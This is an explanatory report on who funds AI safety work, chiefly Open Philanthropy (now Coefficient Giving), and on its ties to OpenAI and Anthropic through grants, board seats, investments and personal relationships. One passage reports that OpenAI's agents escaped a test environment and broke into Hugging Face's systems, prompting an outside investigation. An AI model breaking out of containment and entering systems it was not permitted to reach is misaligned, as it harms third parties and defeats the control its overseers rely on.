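# AI safety funders and their ties to the AI companies: the criticism of Open Philanthropy and the groups it pays

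## Who pays for AI safety work and how they are tied to the AI companies

AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways its makers cannot correct. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, and design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them. Others draft rules, advise governments or train newcomers. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside companies and governments. The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

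Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. People worried about AI helped found or finance all three. Critics inside the safety community, on the American right and at rival companies object to the resulting ties, for quite different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

Some people who fear AI still want to help a company build it, partly for practical reasons. Most AI research happens inside a handful of companies with the best models, ample computing power and high salaries, so a safety researcher who stays away gives up most of the chance to influence what they build. Many also think that somebody will build powerful AI regardless, and that it would be better for a company whose leaders take the danger seriously to do so. A third argument is that researchers will need advanced models to do safety research, and perhaps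 to automate it.

Opponents inside the same community reply that the companies with the strongest safety credentials have done the most to accelerate AI, and they doubt that the safety research makes up for it. Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff set out both positions in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors and organisations. They think the dispute is hard to resolve because it depends on things nobody can yet measure, such as how the technology will develop and what a company's leaders really intend.

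### Where the ties came from

AI safety groups and their funders had close ties to AI companies before Open Philanthropy took an interest in AI. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first aimed to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task), but turned to its dangers in 2005. Its lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and that Thiel became the company's first investor.

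Larger sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with AI risk, and helped found OpenAI, which was then also a non-profit. Around the same time, people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, gained influence in the field. Campos and Schiff single out three of them: the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. This group was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problem of making it safe was tractable. If they are right, researchers can learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives, and the place to do that is a company that trains them.

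Amodei and Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI and later left. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano started the Alignment Research Center. This non-profit later incubated an outside group that tests companies' models. Karnofsky built a grantmaking programme on AI risk that had paid out $330 million by 2023.

The people who build frontier AI and the people who try to prevent its harms move in the same social circles. Campos and Schiff cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They credit these connections with some successes, including the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. But they suggest that the same connections may make it harder for the sector's main organisations to fund work that industry leaders would find hostile, and they write that "the potential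 for conflicts of interest is real". They name no grant that a funder refused on such grounds. The chapter is a better guide to the sector's ideas than to its corporate facts, since it calls OpenAI a subsidiary of Microsoft, which has been a major shareholder but not its parent.

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Coefficient's employees find, investigate and recommend grants, and the foundation supplies most of the money. Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund a grant. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives the example of some conservative groups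 whose policy work might be useful but might not suit Good Ventures.

The organisation said it changed its name as part of a plan to help more donors give well (Coefficient Giving (2025)). Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, with other donors providing just over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026)). AI is one of about a dozen causes it funds, alongside malaria, farm animals and housing.

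The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, is more a process for allocating grants than an ordinary foundation. Part-time recommenders assess applications and the donors pay. For most of the fund's history the donor was Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, whose priorities include restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. About 86 per cent of the fund's 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but also runs its own funds.

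Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is the most recent survey of the field. Manifund is itself a small funder, a platform where donors publicly back projects. The figures below are its estimates for AI safety alone, and the last row is their total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
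| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly recommends grants to other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Takes no money from major AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
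| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | New grant process; Tallinn and Moskovitz among its donors |
| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M | Includes Schmidt Sciences and Manifund |
| Total | about $566M | about $1.85B | |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders' giving grows faster. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for a good part of that growth, and without it Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 62 per cent. The foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area when Manifund updated the survey.

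### Why estimates of Coefficient's share differ

Even the figures for Coefficient's own giving differ, though all of them can be right because they measure different things. The $409 million is the sum of two of its funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million), and the second pays for some things that a stricter count would leave out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) at $351 million, up from $168 million the year before. The chief executive's letter gives a figure of $157 million for technical safety research alone.

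The public record is also incomplete. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, but Manifund could not find it in the public grants database. The 2025 total for the general-risk fund also fell by $12 million over two weeks in September, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. For funders that publish little, the survey relies on guesses.

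The size of the whole field is even less certain. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was roughly 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies donors gave the field $450 million to $750 million, of which the $168 million that Coefficient reports for 2024 would be only 22 to 37 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $168 million covers particular programmes and the larger number covers the whole field, but it shows how much the choice of definitions can change the answer.

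A survey like this one counts some dollars twice, as when Coefficient pays BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which then makes grants of its own. Counting by organisation also understates how much depends on one couple. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and none of that is counted under Coefficient. Coefficient's share is therefore a measure of how much of the field one organisation's staff can steer. To measure dependence on one fortune, it is necessary to add Moskovitz's other gifts and subtract what Coefficient moves for other donors.

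All the estimates strongly suggest that the funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this and reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

### Money, people and access

Some AI safety funders have also funded AI companies. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. AI companies also pay safety groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, supports an AI Safety Fund, which gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients in one round, including the evaluator Apollo Research (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). A group can receive both philanthropic and industry money. The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the industry-backed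 fund among the principal supporters behind the $30 million it secured in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

AI shares are also becoming a source of donations, through the OpenAI Foundation and, prospectively, Anthropic's staff. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told the news site Semafor "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies that their policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to make several such investments over the coming years.

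The personal ties include friendships, marriages, shared employers and a common pool of recruits. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* states that many staff belong to, or have close personal ties with, communities that benefit from its grants. A conflict of interest here means any tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Berger's letter, for example, praises MATS, a training programme that Coefficient has funded since 2019, and adds in a footnote that Berger's wife joined its staff in December. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some at the big AI companies.

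In its September post, Coefficient Giving also encouraged employees of frontier companies to leave and start safety projects with its funding. It competes with those companies for the same people. Berger writes that some of them could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a company.

Safety researchers also depend on the AI companies for access, which is the tie outsiders notice least. Anyone can study a model once it is on sale, but a researcher who wants to examine unreleased versions, internal logs or the details of training needs the company's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Coefficient had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. Redwood's chief scientist,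 Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. TNW called the result the nearest thing to an independent audit of a frontier company's worst incident.

Berger defends such arrangements by arguing that government moves too slowly to do the job and that nobody should want the companies "regulating themselves". That is a reasonable argument for having outside investigators and for philanthropists paying them. It is a weaker answer to the worry about access, because OpenAI still chose whom to let in.

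### Six different charges

Critics of these ties often run several complaints together. Someone who objects that a safety funder once gave money to OpenAI may mean that the money sped the company up, that the gift made it look responsible, or that the people who approved it had friends there. Each of those needs its own evidence, and a funder could be guilty of one and innocent of the rest. There are six charges in all:

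- The funders sped up AI. For this to hold, a company must have built more capable systems sooner than it would have done without the grant, investment or hire in question.
- They lent the companies legitimacy. Officials, recruits, investors or the public must have trusted a company more because safety funders stood behind it, and more than its conduct deserved.
- They judged friends and relatives. Someone with a close personal tie to the people who stood to benefit must have taken part in a decision instead of stepping out of it, which is called recusal.
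- They had money at stake. A funder, or a person who decided on its behalf, must have stood to gain from a company's success while making choices that bore on that company.
- They discouraged criticism. Researchers or advocates must have held back objections that they would otherwise have made in public, because they feared for a grant, a job or their access to a company.
- They helped a company to shape regulation. The rules that funded groups promoted must have served the company at the expense of its rivals or the public, and the company must have influenced the groups' choice of those rules.

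The charges about relatives and money at stake largely concern matters of record, namely who held which shares on what date and who approved what. Proving that someone had a conflict would not show whether it changed the decision. The charge about speed depends on a counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise, and effective altruists have thought about counterfactuals more than most donors. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher who wins a grant to work on a question that ten other teams are also pursuing. The grant may have achieved very little, since another team would probably have found the answer anyway. A funder can use the same reasoning to play down the harm of a grant to an AI company, by arguing that somebody else would have paid. The funder would then need to establish whether that is true and how soon the other money would have come.

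## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. People worried about AI have argued over the grant ever since, and it bears on the charges about speed, legitimacy and personal ties. A lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's private correspondence from the period public.

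### The reasoning behind the grant

Open Philanthropy was to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee that work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

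OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation funded the grant, later recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had been relaxed about it, and that he was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal.

Open Philanthropy thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, arrived within 20 years. It expected that OpenAI would then quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, so it made more sense to be close to a leading developer, and able to react, than to bet on one line of research. It considered two developers, OpenAI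 and DeepMind, to be clearly in the lead. It hoped that working closely with one of them would make safety research more respectable and improve career options for people who did it.

The forecast about OpenAI has held up much better than most predictions from 2017. The company released ChatGPT within six years and remains one of the leading developers. But the same forecast made it more important to ask whether the money would speed OpenAI up, and Open Philanthropy did not weigh that risk anywhere on the grant page. It wrote that general support for OpenAI would be "likely beneficial on its own", although OpenAI mostly did capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. The main argument for the grant was influence, not faster AI, as its defenders often stress, but Open Philanthropy plainly did not see the extra research money as a drawback.

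Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It wrote on the same page that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, but did not name the ones it had asked. Dario Amodei earned about $384,000 at OpenAI in 2018, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a compilation of the non-profit's tax filings.

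Open Philanthropy was candid in publishing these ties, but it did not mention anyone recusing themselves from the decision. The ties are a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition. It is much less clear whether they changed the decision, since the stated reasons could have persuaded someone with no friends at OpenAI.

### Hoffman's two objections

The blogger Ben Hoffman published two criticisms in April 2017. The first, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, was more about OpenAI than the grant. He argued that the organisation did harm whether or not its research was on the path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

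Hoffman thought it would be easier to make an AI powerful than to align it, so a team in a hurry would probably build a dangerous system before learning how to control it. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work. In his view, DeepMind had such a lead until OpenAI became a credible rival. Now each team might cut corners for fear that the other would finish first. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help other, perhaps less careful, teams catch up.

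Hoffman thought it more likely that neither company's research had much to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI was not dangerous in itself, but it drew money, talent and attention away from groups working directly on the long-run problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined, and would also take up much of Karnofsky's time.

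Some readers replied that the race had never been between only two laboratories, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all doing serious AI research before OpenAI existed. One argued that DeepMind had done far more to start a race through AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, whose victories had hurt national pride in East Asia. Another thought that people would take warnings about AI more seriously from an organisation that also did first-rate AI research. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind, but noted that Open Philanthropy seemed to see the field as he did.

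Later events suggest that he worried too much about diverted money and, if anything, too little about a race. Funding for safety research and the power of OpenAI's models both grew enormously. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The emails show that the founders thought constantly about Google and DeepMind. In January 2018 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse, since Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. This is close to Hoffman's point about openness, though Karpathy wanted OpenAI to compete harder. The commenters were still right that the race had other causes.

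Someone could accept all of this and still want a safety-minded person on OpenAI's board, since OpenAI already existed in 2017. Some people thought Open Philanthropy had found a bargain, because its $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had publicly pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else in exchange for the seat, most obviously an endorsement.

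He was thinking more of someone deciding a year later where to put resources than of people who already followed the subject. That person would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, alongside groups like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hear no public criticism of it, and assume that the experts agreed.

One commenter objected that OpenAI had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's endorsement. It might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for nothing because it valued his advice, and Moskovitz's recollection of Altman's attitude fits that explanation fairly well. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a lot of money after all. Hoffman found this plausible but said his earlier objection would then apply, because Open Philanthropy would be helping a dangerous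 organisation to grow. His two arguments together imply that the grant did direct harm if it was large enough to matter, and that otherwise OpenAI was getting reputation in return.

### How much the money mattered

OpenAI's non-profit never received the full $1 billion its backers pledged. It took in about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2021, according to the filings that ProPublica compiled, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 23 per cent of its donations, rather than the 3 per cent it would have been of $1 billion. Musk, the best known of its early backers, gave $38 million (KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial).

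A critic of the grant on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, made a rougher estimate in 2024. OpenAI had reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. That implies total spending of about $31.6 million, of which $10 million is a little under a third. The total on the tax return is $28.7 million, which makes the share 35 per cent.

Open Philanthropy's money probably all reached OpenAI within two years instead of three. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a supplement to its 2018 return, reports that OpenAI received $20 million that year which an unnamed donor had pledged in 2017. The amount matches what was left of the grant, and The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) lists Good Ventures among OpenAI's major donors for 2018.

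| Year | OpenAI's spending | Share covered by $10M a year | Share covered if $20M came in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7M | 35% | 35% |
| 2018 | $51.5M | 19% | 39% |
| Both years | $80.2M | 25% | 37% |

On either assumption this was a large part of the budget, and it came when OpenAI was losing another large source of money. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter but stopped in 2017 after a quarrel with the other founders over control. Altman testified that this left OpenAI with very little time before its money ran out, and that he and his co-founder Greg Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors (The Mendocino Voice). If $20 million of that was Open Philanthropy's earlier pledge, they had found only about $30 million of new money. Altman had an obvious interest in making Musk's withdrawal sound damaging. Still, the non-profit finished 2018 with net assets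 of $2.2 million, so without the grant it would have needed money from someone else to spend what it did.

After rereading messages from the time and discussing them with Karnofsky, Moskovitz concluded that there was effectively no chance OpenAI would have failed to start up without the grant. More likely, he wrote, it would have run short of cash earlier, and so created its for-profit company and held its 2019 fundraising round sooner. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more.

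He is clearly right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it spent $11.2 million in 2016, before the grant was made. But critics can accept that and still think the grant sped OpenAI up. One person who debated the point with Moskovitz compared cutting-edge AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where more money buys more draws. Each draw might cost $1 million and have a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in serious investment.

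The numbers are only illustrative, but they can be worked through. Thirty draws have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one winner. The grant makes a difference only if it pays for a winner when all the other money has failed to, and the probability of that with *n* other draws is

0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰).

This comes to about 9 per cent with the roughly $103 million that OpenAI got from other donors by 2021, but it would have been about 0.0015 per cent with another $970 million to spend. The objection is much stronger because most of the pledged money never came.

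According to a July 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wanted to expand its cluster from 600 to 5,000 of the chips used to train models. He estimated that the chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. One instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of the total.

Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had watched it raise several rounds of funding because investors liked the story and saw modest progress. OpenAI would not have needed a spectacular result to replace $30 million. The emails support him, since they show that the founders were already discussing a for-profit structure in the summer of 2017. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people they were meeting had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for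 investments", and by March several big companies were interested in investing.

If investors would otherwise have supplied the money, the grant might have slowed OpenAI down by letting it remain a charity for longer before it turned to much larger sums of private money. It might also have sped OpenAI up by paying for experiments that it would otherwise have postponed. The available evidence does not show which effect was larger, and neither looks big enough to have changed the course of AI by itself.

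The effect on recruitment may have been larger, as Hoffman's argument about endorsement would suggest. One defender of the grant, who thought it was probably the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, guessed that people from the effective altruism movement who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The same person thought that the money had mattered very little by comparison, and that the grant was not why most of those people worked there. Amodei and Christiano had joined before it was made.

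### What Karnofsky did with the seat

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before the crisis that cost his successor the seat. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done more harm than good, and guessed that without it, a company less interested in the risks would have been doing similar things. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in early decisions. He seems to have ranked it among Open Philanthropy's better grants, but the circulated transcript is garbled at that sentence, and one reader concluded that he was very unsure.

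OpenAI's tax return for 2017, the year Holden Karnofsky joined the board, lists five directors, including Musk, Altman and Brockman. Moskovitz credits Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance concerns, but adds that it is hard to establish what any one director changed.

The most specific evidence is a September 2017 email from Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who kept Musk informed about it, relaying what Altman had told her. She wrote that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman had mentioned a figure of $100 million. The information is third-hand, and Zilis noted that Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. If the account is accurate, Karnofsky was doing what Open Philanthropy had put him on the board to do, and was using the prospect of more money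 as well as his vote.

Any success was temporary. The founders dropped their for-profit plan that autumn, mainly because they could not agree with Musk about control, but later returned to it. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns. The board had approved the change while Karnofsky was a member, but the published emails don't show how he voted.

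The new structure did include protections. The non-profit's board kept control, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A director with Karnofsky's brief would have wanted these protections, but no public evidence shows that he was responsible for them.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, who had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The three-year grant had ended, but Helen Toner, whom he invited to take his place, also had ties to Open Philanthropy. She had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, where she recommended grants on AI policy, and had since moved to a think tank at Georgetown University that started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

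Meanwhile, donors had lost their influence over OpenAI. Contributions to its non-profit fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021, because the for-profit company was now raising the money from investors. In 2017 Karnofsky was one of five directors and represented a funder that covered about a third of OpenAI's spending. Toner had one vote on a larger board at a time when OpenAI did not need money from Open Philanthropy, her former employer.

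### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Toner's testimony about how the board worked casts doubt on oversight by directors. In a deposition played at the 2026 trial, she said that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports testimony from Zilis, who had been a director herself, that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch. Zilis was close to Musk, who was suing the company, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

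On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members, including Toner, voted to remove Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The testimony suggests that the effort to remove him began outside Open Philanthropy's circle, even though Toner belonged to it. Toner said that the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about those concerns for around a year (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

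Even so, control of the seat was probably decisive in the vote to remove Altman. Four of the six directors voted for it, all but Altman and Brockman, and three votes would not have made a majority. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the board would almost certainly have kept him.

Altman's removal lasted less than a week. Staff signed a petition for his return, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, became closely involved. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Her criticism of the board is more persuasive because she also had complaints about Altman. Under the deal that brought Altman back, Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, gave up their seats. One participant in an online discussion had worried on 18 November,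 while Altman was still out, that this would happen.

Altman later said in a podcast interview that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a kind of governance failure (California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). He benefited from that failure, but he is correct, because the directors could dismiss a chief executive but not make hundreds of employees work for a different one. A safety-minded director in 2023 needed support from staff and investors as well as a vote, and a better-prepared board might have had more of that support.

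Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)), but an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge adopted its verdict. The dispute was over what the founders had promised Musk and whether they had betrayed the non-profit's mission, so the verdict is not evidence of whether Open Philanthropy spent its money well.

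### The review that nobody has seen

In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed to asking whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or how Open Philanthropy itself thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would decide whether to renew the grant. The main test at that point would be whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

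Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any such review. As of November 2025, its grant page still gave no account of the outcome. It had promised to carry out reviews and not to publish them, so it may well have written some. The public has only Karnofsky's short answer on a podcast and Moskovitz's comments in an online discussion. That is very little for a grant of this size, particularly since Open Philanthropy had said exactly what it wanted to find out.

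In 2024, one LessWrong user argued that OpenAI was failing to put safety ahead of capabilities and that anyone could have predicted this, because companies rarely turn down enormous profits. The user said that people who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no personal stake in the outcome, so objective outsiders should re-examine potentially every major decision involving those behind the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano. The user also estimated that the grant money could have run an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade.

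This argument depends on the grant having been an obvious mistake given what people knew in 2017, and several replies denied that it was. One noted that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave him a good chance of staying out, and that critics would hardly be calling the seat useless if he had. Another thought $30 million was still a reasonable price for the seat, and that the mistake was putting so little effort into keeping it. A harsher critic agreed that buying influence could make sense but thought Open Philanthropy had used it terribly. This critic complained that when asked in 2022 about agreements that stop former OpenAI staff from criticising the company, Karnofsky replied that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. He had left the board by then, but he could have asked Toner.

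The sharpest exchange was about blame. One commenter said that in engineering, companies get honest accounts of failures by not punishing the people who give them, and warned that talk of repercussions would make those involved less willing to cooperate. Another replied that this works inside a company because a manager can order an investigation, and asked who could order one here. In practice, only Open Philanthropy and its main donors could. The evidence is too weak to justify shutting anyone out of future decisions, but the case for publishing a review is much stronger. Even the commenter who objected to scapegoating wanted a detailed investigation if the grant had been a big mistake.

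## Safety donors as investors in Anthropic and the promise not to push the frontier

When Anthropic first raised money in 2021, some funders of AI safety work bought shares in it. Shareholders, unlike donors, profit when the organization they fund succeeds, so these purchases bear on the criticism about financial stakes as well as those about speed and legitimacy. They also led to a long argument about what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised the buyers.

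### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Some accounts also list Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a large donor to effective altruist causes, as an investor in that round. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX invested later, buying $500 million of non-voting shares.

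Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". Start-ups sell a limited number of shares in each round, so an investor who worries about AI can take the place of one who doesn't, and can then press the founders to be careful. At Anthropic, Tallinn argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns. He welcomed a company focused on safety but also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everyone up.

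By the time of the interview, Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting on it in public. He still thought Anthropic was easily the most careful of the companies, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

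The plan had a weakness that signing the letter would not have fixed. Investors who care about safety have influence only while the company needs their money. Tallinn and Moskovitz had that influence in 2021 and lost most of it as others invested larger sums. FTX's purchase was four times the size of the whole first round, and Google had put in another $300 million by the time Tallinn spoke. Amodei later described the same mechanism when he wrote to staff about possible investment from the Gulf states. He acknowledged that the prospect of further money could give those investors "some soft power", and said Anthropic would have to hold firm.

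### Three accounts of a promise

Many people in the safety community believed Anthropic had promised, roughly, to train frontier models for its own research but not sell them, so that it would not push OpenAI and Google to move faster. This belief rests mainly on three people, who are easy to confuse.

Moskovitz came away from a conversation with Amodei thinking that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's own comment was later taken down, but *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, preserves the wording. He does not seem to have said publicly when the conversation took place. The phrase covers only launches, not training, and "meaningfully" does not specify how large an advance would count.

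Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gives the fullest account. He talked to Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would release only its second-best models to the public, and would wait for someone else to release a better one before catching up. He thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy.

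People often credit Gwern's passage to Moskovitz because a widely copied comment introduced it as the Moskovitz quote. But Gwern opens the passage by remarking that Dustin saw no problem in talking about the matter, so Gwern would too. The mistake makes two accounts look like one, and it makes Moskovitz the source for a detailed release policy when only half a sentence of his own words is known.

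Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, is the third. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, reported in late 2025 that Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin keeps most of his sources confidential and Singh has not published an account, so this is much weaker evidence.

Some employees seem to have repeated the idea. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records Ruben Bloom's recollection that in 2022 staff justified working at Anthropic by saying that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Amodei's public statements were softer. On a Future of Life Institute podcast he said Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He did not state this as a policy, though a listener could easily have taken it as one.

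### Claude 3 Opus and the denials

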